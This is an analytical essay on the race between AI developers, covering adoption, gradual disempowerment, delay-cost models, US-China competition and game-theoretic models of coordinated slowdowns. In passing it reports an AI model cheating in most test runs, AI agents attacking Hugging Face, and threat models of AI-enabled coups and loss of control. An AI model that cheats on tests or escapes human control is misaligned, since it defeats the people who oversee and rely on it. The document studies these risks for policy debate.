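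An organisation could instead fix only the most dangerous flaws. Of about 100,000 flaws made public in 2026, attackers are known to have used 1,363, or 1.4 per cent. But nobody can predict exactly which ones attackers will choose, and some of the others may have gone unused only because people patched them in time.

In mid-November 2026, several large systems failed within days of one another, as the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026).

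| What failed | What officials or the company said about the cause |
|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer. Microsoft said AI was not the cause |
| Federal Aviation Administration | A fault in its network, which grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours |
| JPMorgan Chase's online banking | A software bug |
| National Security Agency | Patching of flaws, according to the director of national intelligence |

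The US government said there was "zero" indication that the failures were linked or that criminals had caused them. Security experts told The Straits Times that the rush to patch was probably a major factor, but some of them work for companies that sell help with patching. The National Security Agency's outage is the only one that an official has attributed directly to patching, and AI's part in the others remains unproven.

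Slowing AI development wouldn't remove the security flaws already in software. A slowdown would help if defenders used the extra time to fix them before attackers got better tools. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber adviser who now works for a venture capital firm, says AI lets companies find ten times as many flaws and helps defenders more than attackers. If she is right, giving new models to defenders first would be better than delaying them for everyone. Defenders would lose that head start when a competitor released a similar model without the same restriction.

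### Does slow adoption give institutions time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think that institutions will generally have time to adjust. They made their case in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, and restated it that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they compare AI to electricity. Their argument has four steps:

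1. AI helps or harms people when somebody uses it, not when a developer builds it.
2. Before a new capability changes society, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change.
3. Most of what slows these stages lies outside the AI system, so a better model can't remove it.
4. People therefore have many chances to influence the result, and should worry more about how others use AI than about how fast it improves.

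In Narayanan's example, factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and working methods around them, which took decades.

The adoption figures mostly support this view of the workplace. In 2025, 88 per cent of organisations used AI, according to International Business Times' *AI's Next Infrastructure Question* (2026), but an organisation can count as a user if one department has a chatbot. About 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, according to figures quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor expected 2027 to look much like 2025, and most people's jobs in 2026 are still much as they were in 2025.

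Some of their other predictions have done worse. They doubted that AI would clearly beat trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, but in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, AI increased donations by three times as much as canvassers did. They also thought AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, but METR now attributes most of Anthropic's doubled pace to help from AI. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict limits will hold back its progress.

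In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepts that recursive self-improvement could invalidate the framework, but he still thinks no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. METR's findings don't contradict this, because METR measured how fast one company improves its models, not how fast hospitals or insurers change what they do.

A more serious problem is that the obstacles that slow adoption also slow the response to it, so an institution that is slow to adopt useful tools may be just as slow to adopt safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that American air traffic control is stuck with mid-twentieth-century technology.

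Their argument also works best for institutions that can decide whether to use AI. New York could keep chatbots out of its classrooms, but a bank can't stop criminals from using AI to look for flaws in its software. It has to keep up with them, however slowly it adopts AI itself.

### How competition could take people out of decisions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if AI improves slowly and no AI system ever rebels. The paper observes that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well, partly because people influence them deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they can't ignore people for long.

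If AI does that work, people lose much of this hidden influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which have less reason to listen to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. A government could replace lost wages with payments to everyone, but people would then rely for their income on a state that no longer needed them.

Competition makes people give up control step by step. Suppose ten lenders each take in $100 million a year and spend $97 million, including $4 million on staff who check an AI's loan decisions. Nine dismiss these staff and cut their prices by 4 per cent. Each now takes in $96 million, spends $93 million and still makes $3 million. The tenth has to match their prices to keep its customers, so it loses $1 million a year until it drops the checks too.

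The pressure disappears if the checks save the lender more than they cost, for example by preventing $5 million in bad loans. As with safety testing, the pressure remains if the mistakes mainly hurt outsiders, such as applicants the lender wrongly rejects.

Governments face a similar problem. A country that requires humans to make its military decisions may fear defeat by a rival with faster, automated weapons. Kulveit and colleagues argue that anyone who resists such pressures will eventually lose out to someone who doesn't.

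Some evidence from 2026 is consistent with what Kulveit and colleagues expect. International Business Times reported in December that employees' pay and benefits had fallen to 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income, putting 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But that share had been declining for decades before ChatGPT. It also can't be compared directly with the 60 per cent of economic output that Kulveit and colleagues give as labour's traditional share, which measures something different.

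A better test would be one of the measures they propose, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI or the amount of money AI spends without supervision, but no official statistics cover either. The company that ordered its programmers to double their output shows how the pressure might work. Unless it hires more reviewers, each one has half as much time per change, and letting AI do the reviewing would be an obvious next step. He and colleagues' results don't show that the quality of the work suffered, however.

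New York and Los Angeles are evidence that resistance is possible. Parents and teachers organised, and two large institutions took back a decision they had been leaving to others. But a school district doesn't go out of business if a neighbouring one uses more AI, whereas a lender might if its competitor does. *Gradual Disempowerment* is therefore more convincing about companies and armies than about public services. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, argues that they assume uninterrupted technological progress, which is uncertain.

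The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that AI will spread slowly, but people may still gradually hand over control to it. The outcome depends on whether they use the extra time to choose which decisions to keep making themselves.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether humanity should hand authority to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show a machine is safer than a person, it makes little sense to insist that a person do the job.

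The report also quoted Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay" with handing society over to AI, and Altman also defended human control.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said he opposes AI governing society but often favours AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times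 noted that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks.

He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. The criticism is fair, since all of these companies sell tools that do more and more work without supervision, but it applies to Anthropic too.

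Amodei's distinction is clear in extreme cases but much less clear in between. A benefits office might let AI summarise claims, then recommend decisions, then settle routine claims, and finally draft the rules. Each step is a task, but by the end AI is doing much of the governing. Kulveit and colleagues describe this process, which can happen without anyone wanting it.

Competition could blur the line further. In another remark that Mills collected, Amodei argued in February that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. That may be right, but under that reasoning the least cautious country determines when the others let machines make decisions about killing.

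A slower pace would give legislatures time to choose which decisions a person must make, and give that person time to understand what the AI recommends. It wouldn't make a lender keep checks that its competitors have dropped, or make an army wait when it thinks its enemy won't. That would require rules that also bind the competitors and the enemy.

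## What would be lost if developers competed less?

Rivalry between AI developers keeps prices down, lets dissatisfied customers go elsewhere, and stops any one company from controlling a technology that governments may come to depend on. It may also bring medical advances sooner. Anyone who wants to slow AI down has to account for losing these benefits, and some critics suspect that the companies asking for a slowdown mainly want protection from cheaper rivals. Most of the benefits, though, come from having several sellers and don't require them to race to be first.

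### What users gain from rivals

Even *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which warns at length about a corporate AI race, grants that competition can create more useful products. Competition can also lower prices, which lets more people use them. Suppose 100 million people would use an AI tutor if it were free, and a million of them drop out for every dollar on the monthly price. Serving each user costs $10 a month. A monopolist makes the most money by charging $55, which leaves 45 million users. If rivals push the price down to $15, leaving a little to pay for training, 85 million people use it.

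Rivals also sell different kinds of products. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that OpenAI and Anthropic face cheaper competition from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, whose models customers can adapt and run on their own computers. A hospital could use such a model without sending patients' records to an AI company. A monopolist that sold access only through its own servers would have little reason to offer this option.

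Having several developers also makes faults easier to recognise. In Gray Swan's tests, one of Google's models cheated in most runs and one of OpenAI's hardly ever did. If Google's model were the only one on the market, people might think all AI agents cheat. The comparison shows that a developer can do much better, and customers can switch to a competitor if Google doesn't improve.

Wide access also helps criminals. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that in July, leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models at cyberattacks. Users can often remove an open model's safeguards easily. A monopolist could choose to keep dangerous abilities from the public for longer.

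### One company, or a few acting together

A monopolist could also use those abilities itself. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power. People who attempt a coup today need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, many of whom may refuse. AI systems that could do the work of those soldiers and officials might obey whoever controls them. The danger is greater if one group has exclusive access to the best systems, because nobody else can detect or resist what it does.

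More developers also means more people who might try to seize power. If each company's leaders have a 5 per cent chance of trying, the chance that somebody tries is 5 per cent with one company and about 19 per cent with four. But with four companies of similar strength, the other three could help a government stop the attempt, so competition protects people only while no developer is far ahead.

A cartel could remove much of the protection that competition provides, even if several companies remained on the market. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The companies had the technology to do better. An agreement among AI developers could set a minimum standard of safety, but it could also assure each developer that no rival would exceed it.

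Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that merging firms can make the race to AGI safer in some circumstances. Dziuda, a coauthor, told the University of Chicago that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support the remaining ones so they have room for safety work. The researchers also see merit in a cautious public project, which could encourage private developers to be more careful. But the danger in their model is unsafe AI. A company could also build safe AI and use it to dominate everyone else, and merging its competitors into it would make that more likely.

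A government that halts AI development can also concentrate power. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could move the work into the military, where the public would see less of it. Enforcing a pause might also require a powerful system of surveillance and control.

### What would a year's delay cost?

If AI is going to save lives, delaying it will lead to deaths it would have prevented. Suppose it would prevent 8 million deaths a year, about an eighth of all deaths, and that a disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive. A year's delay would lead to 8 million more deaths, while lowering the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points would save 8 million lives on average. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance by more than 0.1 points, for example from 10 per cent to 9.8.

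The answer depends heavily on what one assumes about the benefits, the disaster and the people who count.

| Change to the example | Reduction in risk that justifies a year's wait |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 percentage points |
| AI would prevent all 62 million deaths a year | 0.8 |
| The disaster would kill 800 million people | 1 |
| Each person saved gains 10 years, and each person killed loses 40 | 0.025 |
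| Extinction would also prevent 100 billion future lives | 0.007 |

The example may overstate the harm from delay, because building a model a year later does not necessarily delay a medicine by a year. If clinical trials and factories are the main limits, patients may get the medicine only slightly later. The example may also understate the harm, because AI could do far more than prevent an eighth of deaths.

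Bostrom makes that second argument. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might cure ageing. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, the average person could expect another 1,400 years of life instead of 40. Launching AI would then increase life expectancy if its risk of killing everyone were below 97 per cent, because even a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years. If AI added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33 per cent.

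Bostrom compares this to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, where the patient may still do better by waiting for a safer operation. In the model, 2.5 per cent of people die each year before the launch and so miss their chance of a very long life. If the risk of disaster is 20 per cent, waiting another year has to lower it by about 2 percentage points to make up for those deaths. If safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best wait is only eight months.

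That result depends on a death rate about three times too high for the near future. In the model, everyone has the same yearly chance of dying, whatever their age, set to match an average of 40 remaining years of life. But the actual 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. With only the death rate corrected, a year's wait is worthwhile if it lowers a 20 per cent risk by at least about 0.6 points, and the best wait is roughly ten years.

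### Discounting the future

People who care less about the distant future have less reason to gamble on a very long life. If each year counts for 3 per cent less than the year before, 1,400 more years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and an ordinary 40 are worth about 18 such years. If the only alternative is never launching, the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch then falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent.

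The effect can reverse if AI also makes life much better, because an impatient person wants the improvement sooner. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times.

| Risk now, and how fast it falls | No discounting | 3% discounting | 3% discounting, and life becomes twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling by a tenth a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | None |
| 20%, halving every year | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
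| 50%, falling by a tenth a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50%, falling by a hundredth a year | None | 29 years | None |

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk is worth taking for faster economic growth. He supposes that AI would raise growth to 10 per cent a year but bring a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, so that risk is equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption. Growth of 10 per cent outweighs that loss, so society should go ahead. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, the loss would be 12 per cent, and society should stop at once.

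As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. In Jones's model, society should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If every doubling of income brings the same gain in wellbeing, society reaches that point after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the chance of extinction has reached one in three. If extra money loses its value faster, so that wellbeing approaches a ceiling, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

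Longer lives change this conclusion much more than greater wealth does. In a second version of the model, society takes the whole risk at once. The table shows the highest acceptable chance of extinction when wellbeing has the same upper limit.

| What AI brings | No change in death rates | Death rates halve |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 4.9% | 29% |
| Unlimited consumption | 7.1% | 30% |
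| Unlimited consumption, with the future discounted less | 3.1% | 91% |

Even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because more wealth can add only so much to a rich person's enjoyment. Doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years justifies a much larger risk. Giving the future more weight makes extinction worse, but it also makes longer lives for future people more valuable, and in this model the second effect can outweigh the first.

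### Whose lives count?

The 91 per cent result comes from adding up years of life regardless of who gets them, so extra years for people not yet born count as compensation for killing people alive now. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and acknowledges that many people would disagree. Anyone who thinks the end of humanity is bad beyond the deaths it involves should accept less risk than these figures suggest.

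Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. This removes the main reason for extreme caution, which is that extinction would also prevent every later generation. People's interests still conflict, since an 85-year-old may have no other hope of living much longer, while a child can wait decades for a safer launch. Poor and ill people also have more to gain from hurrying, but they have not agreed to the risk, and nobody can guarantee that they would receive any resulting treatment.

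Bostrom's paper says that a full assessment would have to include other considerations, and it doesn't recommend a particular policy. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. The dispute is only partly moral. Two people who agree about whose lives count could still disagree about whether the risk is 1 per cent or 50 per cent, or about how much another year of safety research would reduce it.

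These calculations compare launch dates as if somebody could choose one, so they don't justify a race, in which a company has to launch if it would lose its lead by waiting. Bostrom prefers to move quickly towards very capable AI and then pause briefly before using it widely, so that researchers can study the finished system. A developer with a long lead could do this on its own, but Bostrom notes that fierce competition leaves less time for such a pause because any lead lasts only a few months.

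### Do calls to slow down protect the leaders?

A company that is ahead benefits from rules that stop others from catching up. A safety rule that costs every developer $50 million a year takes 0.1 per cent of revenue from a company with $50 billion in sales, but half the revenue of one with $100 million. The larger company might welcome the rule even if it did nothing for safety.

Amodei's plan for pacing AI would place outside evaluators in every frontier company, establish shared rules among developers in democracies, and coordinate with China. Karpf argues that all these proposals benefit Anthropic, which already follows many of the practices it wants governments to require of others. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition, since Anthropic did not delay its share sale.

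Karpf's most specific objection is that if evaluators sit among Anthropic's staff, do similar work and earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs there. Banks also have supervisors working inside them, but the government requires this and can impose heavy fines. Karpf thinks the evaluators will probably end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to check its client Enron. This is an argument for well-paid public inspectors with legal powers, not against inspection itself.

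Others use the charge to argue for less regulation. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, complained in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024) that bad government policy threatens small technology companies. Andreessen had earlier accused some AI executives of wanting a government-protected cartel. Investors in start-ups have a financial interest in less regulation, because rules that burden young companies reduce the value of their investments.

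The writer Cory Doctorow, in *The real AI fight* (2023), objected that both alarm and enthusiasm about superintelligence assume chatbots are on their way to it, an assumption that suits the companies selling them. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, a November 2026 report for Tom's Hardware, Stokel-Walker points out that large American developers were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models were eroding their commercial advantage.

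That timing is suspicious, but sincere warnings would have come at the same time. Models were becoming both more dangerous and easier to copy in 2026, so companies had more reason to issue warnings whether they were worried about the danger or wanted to protect their profits. There is more reason for suspicion when a company asks for limits on its rivals' products than when it accepts limits on its own.

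Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that a company can also sincerely want a rule for selfish reasons. In the payoff table for two developers, a developer that cared nothing for the public would give up as much as 4 for a rule that made both of them careful, since each would then get 5 instead of 1. It would not follow the same rule if only its rival had to, so its behaviour without the rule is weak evidence of whether it wants one.

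The same researchers find that a company can sometimes gain by being the first to commit to putting more into safety and moving more slowly. If its promise is convincing, its rivals have less reason to hurry, and all the companies may end up better off. But the promise has to be hard to break, and several developers have already dropped their promises to pause.

One way to judge a proposed rule is to ask who would have to change most. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would most affect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A ban on open-weight models would mainly affect their competitors, and an expensive licence for every developer would most affect small ones. Any of these might be justified on safety grounds, but companies asking for the ban or the licence should have to provide better evidence.

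### Would China take the lead?

The most influential objection in Washington is that China would overtake the United States. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America paused AI to work on safety, it might find itself "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", according to Lawfare. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a unilateral ban on superintelligence would give China an enormous advantage. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the institute cited the Chinese company Alibaba, which had announced a plan to develop superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

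Chinese developers are close behind in the quality of their released models but seem much further behind in computing power. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, so it doesn't mean that China has 7 per cent of America's total computing power. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

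A country with much less computing power can still produce good models a few months after the leaders, because copying a result takes less experimentation than achieving it first. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 were rapidly closing the gap. Computing power would matter more if China had to make new advances itself, serve billions of users or run millions of AI researchers.

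If Chinese models are four to seven months behind and keep improving at the same rate, the United States could pause alone for two months and still be ahead, but a year's pause would let China catch up. Chinese models might then take the lead, but they would advance more slowly than before, because their developers would have fewer chips and no better American models to learn from. Competition with China is therefore a strong argument against a long unilateral halt, but a weak one against a few more weeks of testing.

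It also assumes that winning the race would be safe. Suppose a country values winning at 100 and losing at −100, has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and faces a 20 per cent chance that AI escapes everyone's control. The outcomes in which AI stays under control add 0.8 × (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100), or 48, to the expected value of racing. If losing control is worse than −240, that expected value falls below zero, and even the likely winner would do better if neither country raced. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses a more detailed model and similarly concludes that a moratorium can serve countries' own interests if losing control would be bad enough. According to a RAND model, incentives will probably continue to favour acceleration. The disagreement is largely about how likely and how bad the governments concerned think a loss of control would be.

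*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two dangers of racing besides loss of control. The United States might lose the race, and fear of a sudden shift in power might start a war. A government that expected its rival's AI to find its submarines or block its missiles could be tempted to strike first, even if the AI couldn't do either. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum) argues that supporters of racing overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives.

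### Can talk of a race create one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. People who believe they are in a race may see consultation and safety work as delays, and their rivals may respond by hurrying too.

The assurance game shows how this could happen. In that game, being careful was the better choice only if a developer thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to be careful too. If speeches and news reports lower a government's estimate from 80 per cent to 50, it should start to hurry, although the rival has done nothing new. The rival then sees real evidence of a race. Something similar happened in 1960, when John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, although the United States was well ahead. The United States went on to build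 many more missiles.

Ó hÉigeartaigh later returned to the subject in *The most dangerous fiction*, a chapter on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race. Rendall and colleagues agree that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. But Chinese policy is hard to read. Webster notes that in a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called both for openness and innovation and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Alibaba's plans also show that a Chinese company can aim for superintelligence even if it isn't a national goal.

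Rhetoric can't be the whole cause, since developers would still compete for customers and armies for better weapons if nobody used the word "race". But it can make competition harder to restrain, and some people who use it benefit from that. Lawfare notes that American politicians and companies often cite China as a reason to regulate domestic AI companies lightly. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta would gain from light regulation, called in August 2026 for measures to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". Calls for speed deserve the same suspicion that Karpf directs at calls for a slowdown.

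### Competing on quality without competing to be first

Lower prices, more choice and protection against abuse all require several independent developers, but not a large reward for beating the others by a month. Gan's model likewise separates the contest for the prize from the other reasons to hurry. A policy could reduce the reward for coming first without merging any companies.

Variety among AI models may also make developers less likely to release them too early. Choi and colleagues find that a first-mover advantage is more likely to cause premature releases when developers' technologies are more alike. A market in which several developers offer nearly identical models may therefore keep much of the danger of a race while giving users less benefit from choice.

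Suppose every new model had to spend three months with independent testers before release. Companies could no longer get ahead by cutting the tests short, but one that finished a model in January would still release it a month before one that finished in February. If both had to release on 1 June, finishing in January would bring no extra sales, and customers could compare the two models and their prices on the same day. The companies might still rush to meet the June deadline, and patients or businesses might have to wait for something useful.

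The separation is also less clear for AI than for most products, because release dates don't limit how developers use models internally. If recursive self-improvement becomes the main prize, companies could compete fairly on price and quality while privately racing to build the next model.

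## What would let rivals slow down together?

Rival developers can slow down together if they think the danger is serious enough and can see one another's progress in time to respond. By December 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies had said they would like a slower race, and Anthropic had begun to slow some of its own work. But the companies have signed nothing that limits how fast any of them can go, and American companies that agreed on such a limit among themselves would risk breaking antitrust law.

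### How much danger it takes

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published two models of this problem in 2026. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can develop at any speed from a complete pause to full speed, and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge also advances, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. The firms face no risk while the more advanced one stays within what safety knowledge can handle, but once it goes further, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good. The firms can race, or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

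Let α be the rate at which full-speed development raises a firm's own profits, and β the rate at which it lowers its rival's profits. Safety knowledge advances at a fraction *g* of full speed. In the simplest version, the hazard is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety.

If both firms race instead of pacing, each develops faster by 1 − *g*, and their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If λ is smaller than that, both do better by racing, so they race. If λ is larger, both would be better off pacing, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing would lose (1 − *g*)α, because its own profits would grow more slowly and the rival's progress would hurt it as much as before. Racing can therefore continue until λ exceeds (1 − *g*)α, at which point a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

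Suppose α is 10 per cent a month, β is 6 per cent, and safety knowledge advances at half of full speed.

| Hazard per month when capability is ahead of safety | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Race |
| 2% to 5% | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 5% | Pace |

Between 2 and 5 per cent, this is an assurance game. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, two evenly matched firms are each worth 16 per cent more if both slow down than if both race. But a leader that slows down while its rival races is 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced too, and that loss is enough to keep both racing.

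Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms give up less speed. If safety knowledge advanced at four fifths of full speed, the two thresholds in the table would fall to 0.8 and 2 per cent. Pacing also has to start early enough. If capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader loses so much by waiting for safety to catch up that it prefers to keep racing.

The firms in this model care only about their own profits, so real companies that also worry about the public should find pacing easier. But executives who think the hazard is below the lower threshold will race even if inspectors show them everything their rivals are doing.

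### When progress is hidden

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents companies' private use of unreleased models as a fixed delay. Until the delay ends, a firm's progress is hidden from its rival and earns no money. Both firms agree to slow down, and each threatens to race forever if it catches the other cheating. If the delay is long, a firm that cheats can build a large lead before its rival responds.

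If we use the same numbers and value each month's profits at 5 per cent less than the previous month's, the paper's formula gives the longest delay at which neither firm would cheat.

| Hazard per month | Longest delay that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 2.2% | 2 months |
| 2.5% | 6 months |
| 3% | 12 months |
| 4% | 29 months |
| Above 5% | Any delay |

Inspectors inside each company could cut the delay in detecting violations almost to nothing. They would help most when the danger is only just high enough to make slowing down worthwhile, because a few months of undetected violations would then be enough to ruin an agreement.

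In this model, a system becomes dangerous only when its developer releases it. But the attack on Hugging Face came from a system that OpenAI was still testing, so inspectors would also help spot dangers unrelated to cheating.

### Why more transparency can hurt at first

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers a harder case, in which a firm that stops can never restart. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops. If each can see immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, they stop no later than when the hazard equals the percentage gain in profits from going further.

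Rivals develop a technology further before stopping when the reward for leading is larger. In one example, two firms share a prize that grows as the technology improves. If they always split it equally, they stop after about 1 unit of development, as a monopolist would, but if the firm with better technology gets a larger share, they stop after about 3.5 units.

Cooperation becomes harder when a firm suspects that its rival will never stop. In another example, racing is extremely dangerous, with a 63 per cent chance of disaster in each period, taken here as a year. Each firm thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. They could agree to stop on the same day, but each would be tempted to keep going until it had seen the other stop. The table shows what each choice is worth to a firm, in years of its current profits.

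| Average time before a firm notices that its rival has stopped | Stop on the agreed day | Wait until the rival has visibly stopped | Stop first, with no agreed day | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

If a firm needs four years to learn that its rival has stopped, waiting for proof is too dangerous, so an agreement to stop on the same day can hold. If it needs one year, each firm does better to wait for proof than to stop on the agreed day, so the agreement falls apart. Stopping first is still worse than never stopping, so both firms race until disaster. If it needs three months, a firm can risk stopping first, because a willing rival will soon notice and follow. Somewhat better monitoring can therefore be worse than poor monitoring, while fast monitoring is better than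 both.

With more trust, a firm would stop first even if news travelled more slowly. The firms need very little trust in this example because racing is so likely to kill them both, and they would need more if the danger were milder.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, faster news always makes pacing easier. The main difference is that a firm that has slowed down can speed up again if its rival cheats. A reversible slowdown therefore requires less trust than a permanent halt, which is a good reason to try a reversible slowdown first.

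### What one company can do alone

A company can slow down alone, but Gan finds that this achieves much less than slowing down under an agreement. In his model, three racing developers each put half their computing power into capability research and face a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. The table shows what happens when one of them cuts its research and the other two respond in their own interests.

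| Research share of the developer that slows down | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe | If all three made the same cut | Share of the joint benefit achieved alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

The rivals slow down a little because they are now more likely to win and so have more to lose in a catastrophe. But each also gains more from a month's lead, because the contest between the two is closer, and this pushes them to speed up. When a developer makes only a small cut, the rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times what each company is worth without it, and speed up if the prize is smaller. With four developers, the prize would have to be more than eight times that value for the rivals to slow down.

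By Gan's figures, one company's extreme restraint would still lower the probability of catastrophe by 18 percentage points. The public would benefit enormously, but the company would lose most of its chance of winning. A joint promise to slow down wouldn't last without enforcement, since each developer would gain by breaking it.

### Amodei's plan

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said he thought so. Amodei agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", as Fudenberg and Koh recount.

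By September, Amodei had decided that developers had to slow down anyway. AI had been helping to build its successors since roughly the summer, and progress had sped up. He also thought that a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
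2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Amodei says some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, while recognising how hard it would be to verify.

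Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. Models then were too weak to deceive people or to act coherently on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. Gan's results also depend on this assumption.

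Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced their support, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The open letter of July 2026 asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. It had grown from 1,134 signatures to 1,386 by mid-September. Fudenberg and Koh describe the signatories as computer scientists, though the letter's title calls them employees of frontier AI companies.

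Embedded evaluators address hidden progress, and the proposed limits would bind several rivals at once. The plan does less to persuade an executive who thinks the danger is small. The evaluators' reports might persuade that executive, but only if they contain alarming findings and the company lets other people read them.

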